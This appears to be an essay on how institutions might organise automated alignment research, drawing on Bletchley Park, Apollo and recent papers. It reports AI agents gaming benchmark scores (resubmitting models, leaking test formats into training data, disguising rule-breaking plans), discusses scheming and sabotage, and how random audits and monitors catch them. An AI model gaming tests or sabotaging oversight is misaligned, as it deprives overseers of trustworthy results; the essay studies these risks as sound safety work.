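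AI weakens the lesson that an institution must grow slowly because training is slow, but it does much less to remove the need for knowledgeable people. Like a human gatekeeper, an AI gatekeeper can't make up for colleagues' lack of background knowledge. As long as people decide whether to release a model, they need to understand the evidence well enough to disagree with a summary of it.

### Labor that changes within months

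OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has doubled about ten times as fast as Bletchley Park's staff did. A Wren who learned to run a bombe could expect to do much the same job a year later, whereas an agent's replacement may do quite different work. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on longer tasks nearly tripled between March and October 2026, so a careful division of labor may be out of date before people have learned to use it.

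Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment research into four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of safety tests on a new model |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for a particular behavior |
| Formalization | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding which research directions deserve support |

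In March 2026, Africa expected AI to carry out nearly all specified tasks within 6 to 12 months, but not to replace human judgment in formalization or strategy within 18 months. That order is plausible because people can specify and check execution more easily than judgment. The dates are less certain, given how much work OpenAI's researchers already credited to a coding agent by November.

The number of agents can matter as well as their ability. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interacting models can magnify one another's biases or develop new ones, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to group size. A successful trial with ten agents is therefore limited evidence that a thousand would also succeed.

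Arrangements that depend on a worker's particular abilities are likely to become outdated. Common formats and tests can last much longer because they apply to the result rather than to how it was produced. For example, CASP's blind test of protein structure prediction worked as well for AlphaFold2 as it had for the methods of 1994.

### Can the workers be trusted?

Bletchley's recruiters personally knew many of the codebreakers they hired, and most wartime scientists badly wanted their side to win. This made it reasonable for OSRD to describe a problem and let its contractors choose the method. Carlsmith fears that AI systems might scheme, and systems that did could not safely be given that freedom. A long record of good work is weak protection against scheming, as the xz Utils backdoor showed when a human contributor built up such a record before planting it.

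Chen and colleagues looked for a milder problem, agents cheating to get better scores. Their monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied a test's format into their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods reported as successes came from these attempts.

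That result is encouraging, but it counts only the cheating the researchers caught, and they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Cheating for a score is also different from secretly working against the people in charge, so the 2.4 percent figure is weak evidence of how common sabotage would be.

Random audits could catch repeated sabotage. Suppose a team thoroughly examines a random 5 percent of its results, and this always reveals any sabotage in them. If agents sabotage 100 results, the team has a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one. If they sabotage a single crucial result, the chance is only 5 percent, so the team should always examine the results that matter most.

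Catching one dishonest AI agent gives an institution evidence about every copy of the same model, an advantage over human employees, whose dishonesty reveals little about their colleagues. The institution can use this evidence only if it is prepared to stop all the copies and recheck their earlier work.

The safest precedent is the Equational Theories Project, where nobody had to trust a proof's author. Chen and colleagues similarly used the operating system to block agents' access to the final test data, so they did not have to trust the agents to stay away from it.

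### Research without an outside test

Engineers could test a radar set or a rocket by using it, but many alignment questions can't be tested this way, because the event that would settle them is the disaster researchers want to prevent. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if no AI system sabotages anything.

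Their argument is about tasks that have no clear standard of success and where human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what to infer from a model's score on an honesty test about how it will behave when it has real power. Another is combining many results that depend on the same assumptions.

Shared assumptions can greatly reduce how much evidence a group of papers provides. Suppose a new model has a 50 percent chance of scheming, and ten papers each accurately report a result that is three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 59,049 to 1. If all ten results depend entirely on one assumption, they provide only as much evidence as a single paper. The odds are then 3 to 1, which leaves a 25 percent chance of scheming.

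Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which might reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. More research means more hidden connections between results, and some future arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

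In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but alignment researchers may get no second attempt with a model that could cause a catastrophe. They can still learn from failures in weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more hidden errors in AI research than in human research, but they have not measured the difference.

Chen and colleagues studied ten alignment problems that do have tests, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each problem, the agents developed training methods to try to raise a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Each training run took about half an hour on one processor.

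The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark and took the geometric mean. A method that achieved 80 percent on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 percent but a geometric mean of zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

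On all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The selected methods also worked on larger models, and in most cases they reduced bad behavior in open-ended test conversations. When agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvement did not carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each method. The agents beat the best human method on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour each, five agents would cost about $130 for that time, excluding the hardware for training. A researcher paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

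The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for dividing the work in a way in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

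In a more realistic task, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to develop training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 percent in a behavioral audit. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve scores on that kind of audit, which covered only the ten known problems.

The two papers are compatible, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Together, the papers suggest that AI labor is already useful where people have built several good tests, but that it is still hard to tell whether the tests measure the right thing.

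It is unclear how much alignment research falls on each side. Carlsmith thinks a lot of it resembles ordinary science, where companies will want to solve evaluation problems for commercial reasons. But Carlsmith adds that mistakes in ordinary science may matter less, and that the solutions could arrive too late to help with alignment.

### The famous cases are mostly successes

People study Bletchley Park and Apollo because they succeeded. Suppose 80 percent of all emergency research programs gave their scientists a lot of freedom, and the freedom made no difference. About 80 percent of the famous successes would still have given their scientists that freedom, and a historian who studied only the successes might conclude that freedom caused them.

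In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues use this failure as an example of a whole field holding a poorly supported belief until experiments and a new theory forced it to change. More researchers with the same assumption would probably have produced more papers about the aether.

*AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* (Lovén, 2026) describes how credit-rating agencies, whose job was checking, failed even though they had a long record and a reputation to protect. The agencies took fees from the companies they rated, yet their ratings of ordinary corporate debt were informative for three decades. Then financial products became more complicated, fees rose, and issuers could shop around for a favorable rating. Regulations also required ratings whether or not they were accurate.

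An AI company that chooses and pays its own evaluator could create a similar conflict of interest. A label that says a result was checked is also not enough. Lovén cites a review of 14 articles with a journal's open-data badge, which found that only one article's results could be fully reproduced.

Lessons are more convincing when they have a clear mechanism and explain a failure. Curl's queues support the lesson that research needs review capacity, and the Apollo fire supports the lesson that bad news needs to reach people who can act on it. The migration studies in mathematics and chemistry are also less vulnerable to bias toward success stories, because economists chose those cases for their unusual circumstances, not their outcomes.

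### Are institutions the bottleneck?

Some researchers think plans for automated alignment research focus too much on how capable the AI is. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, criticizes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters have used that assumption to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that progress depends mainly on building institutional capacity.

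A related view is that organizations should stop looking for an AI substitute for a scientist and learn to manage fleets of specialized agents. Factories divided the craft into new jobs and developed new kinds of management and quality control, rather than building machines to replicate whole craftsmen. On this view, research groups should change their routines now, while the agents' mistakes are still fairly easy to find and learn from.

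One objection is that better models will remove these barriers. A capable agent could write documentation, coordinate a thousand others and notice when two teams are duplicating work. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from an experienced researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. Some people also expect training on a wider range of tasks to make AI good at research that humans can't easily check.

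This reply is strong when the barrier is itself work. But the experiment by Chen and colleagues also partly supports the other side, because people designed the forum, the rules and the hidden tests before the agents started. And Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI's success at tasks people can judge, such as writing, shows that it will succeed at tasks they can't.

Better models are less likely to remove barriers of authority or trust. If a committee must approve a release, a more capable agent doesn't give anyone else the right to approve it. Lovén argues that readers will stop trusting institutions that delegate too much judgment to AI. Lovén calls the amount readers will accept "integration capacity" and thinks that checking AI's judgments can raise it, though nobody has measured it yet.

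### Preparations that survive

Seven preparations still make sense after these comparisons. None depends on AI reviewers being independent, agents being honest, or agents' abilities staying the same. The value of these preparations in alignment research is mostly untested, and each suits some tasks better than others.

| Preparation | Earlier example | Alignment work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Several tests chosen in advance, with the answers hidden from the workers | CASP | Specified execution, such as reducing a known kind of deception |
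| A check that uses a different method from the original work | Blanch's differences | Proofs, code and data analysis |
| The same checks for every contributor, whatever its record | The Equational Theories Project | Monitoring software and safety tests, where hidden sabotage could do great harm |
| Reserved time for review, and a limit on new work when it runs out | Curl's July pause | Open-ended experiments, which can produce more results than people can read |
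| A record of what each result depends on | Apollo's configuration control | Safety cases that combine many results |
| Experts who still do some research themselves | The tenth of its budget that von Braun's center spent on its own work | Formalization, where somebody has to judge whether a definition captures the real concern |
| A person who hears bad news directly and has the authority to act on it | Section heads with access to RAF commanders | Strategic judgment, including whether to release a model |

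The first two are the most reliable because they depend least on opinion, but they cover the work already easiest to automate. A record of dependencies can show that ten papers used the same dataset, but it may omit an assumption that nobody thought to write down.

Expert judgment takes the longest to develop. People acquire it by doing research, so a company that hands all its experiments to AI agents may later have nobody on staff who can judge the results.
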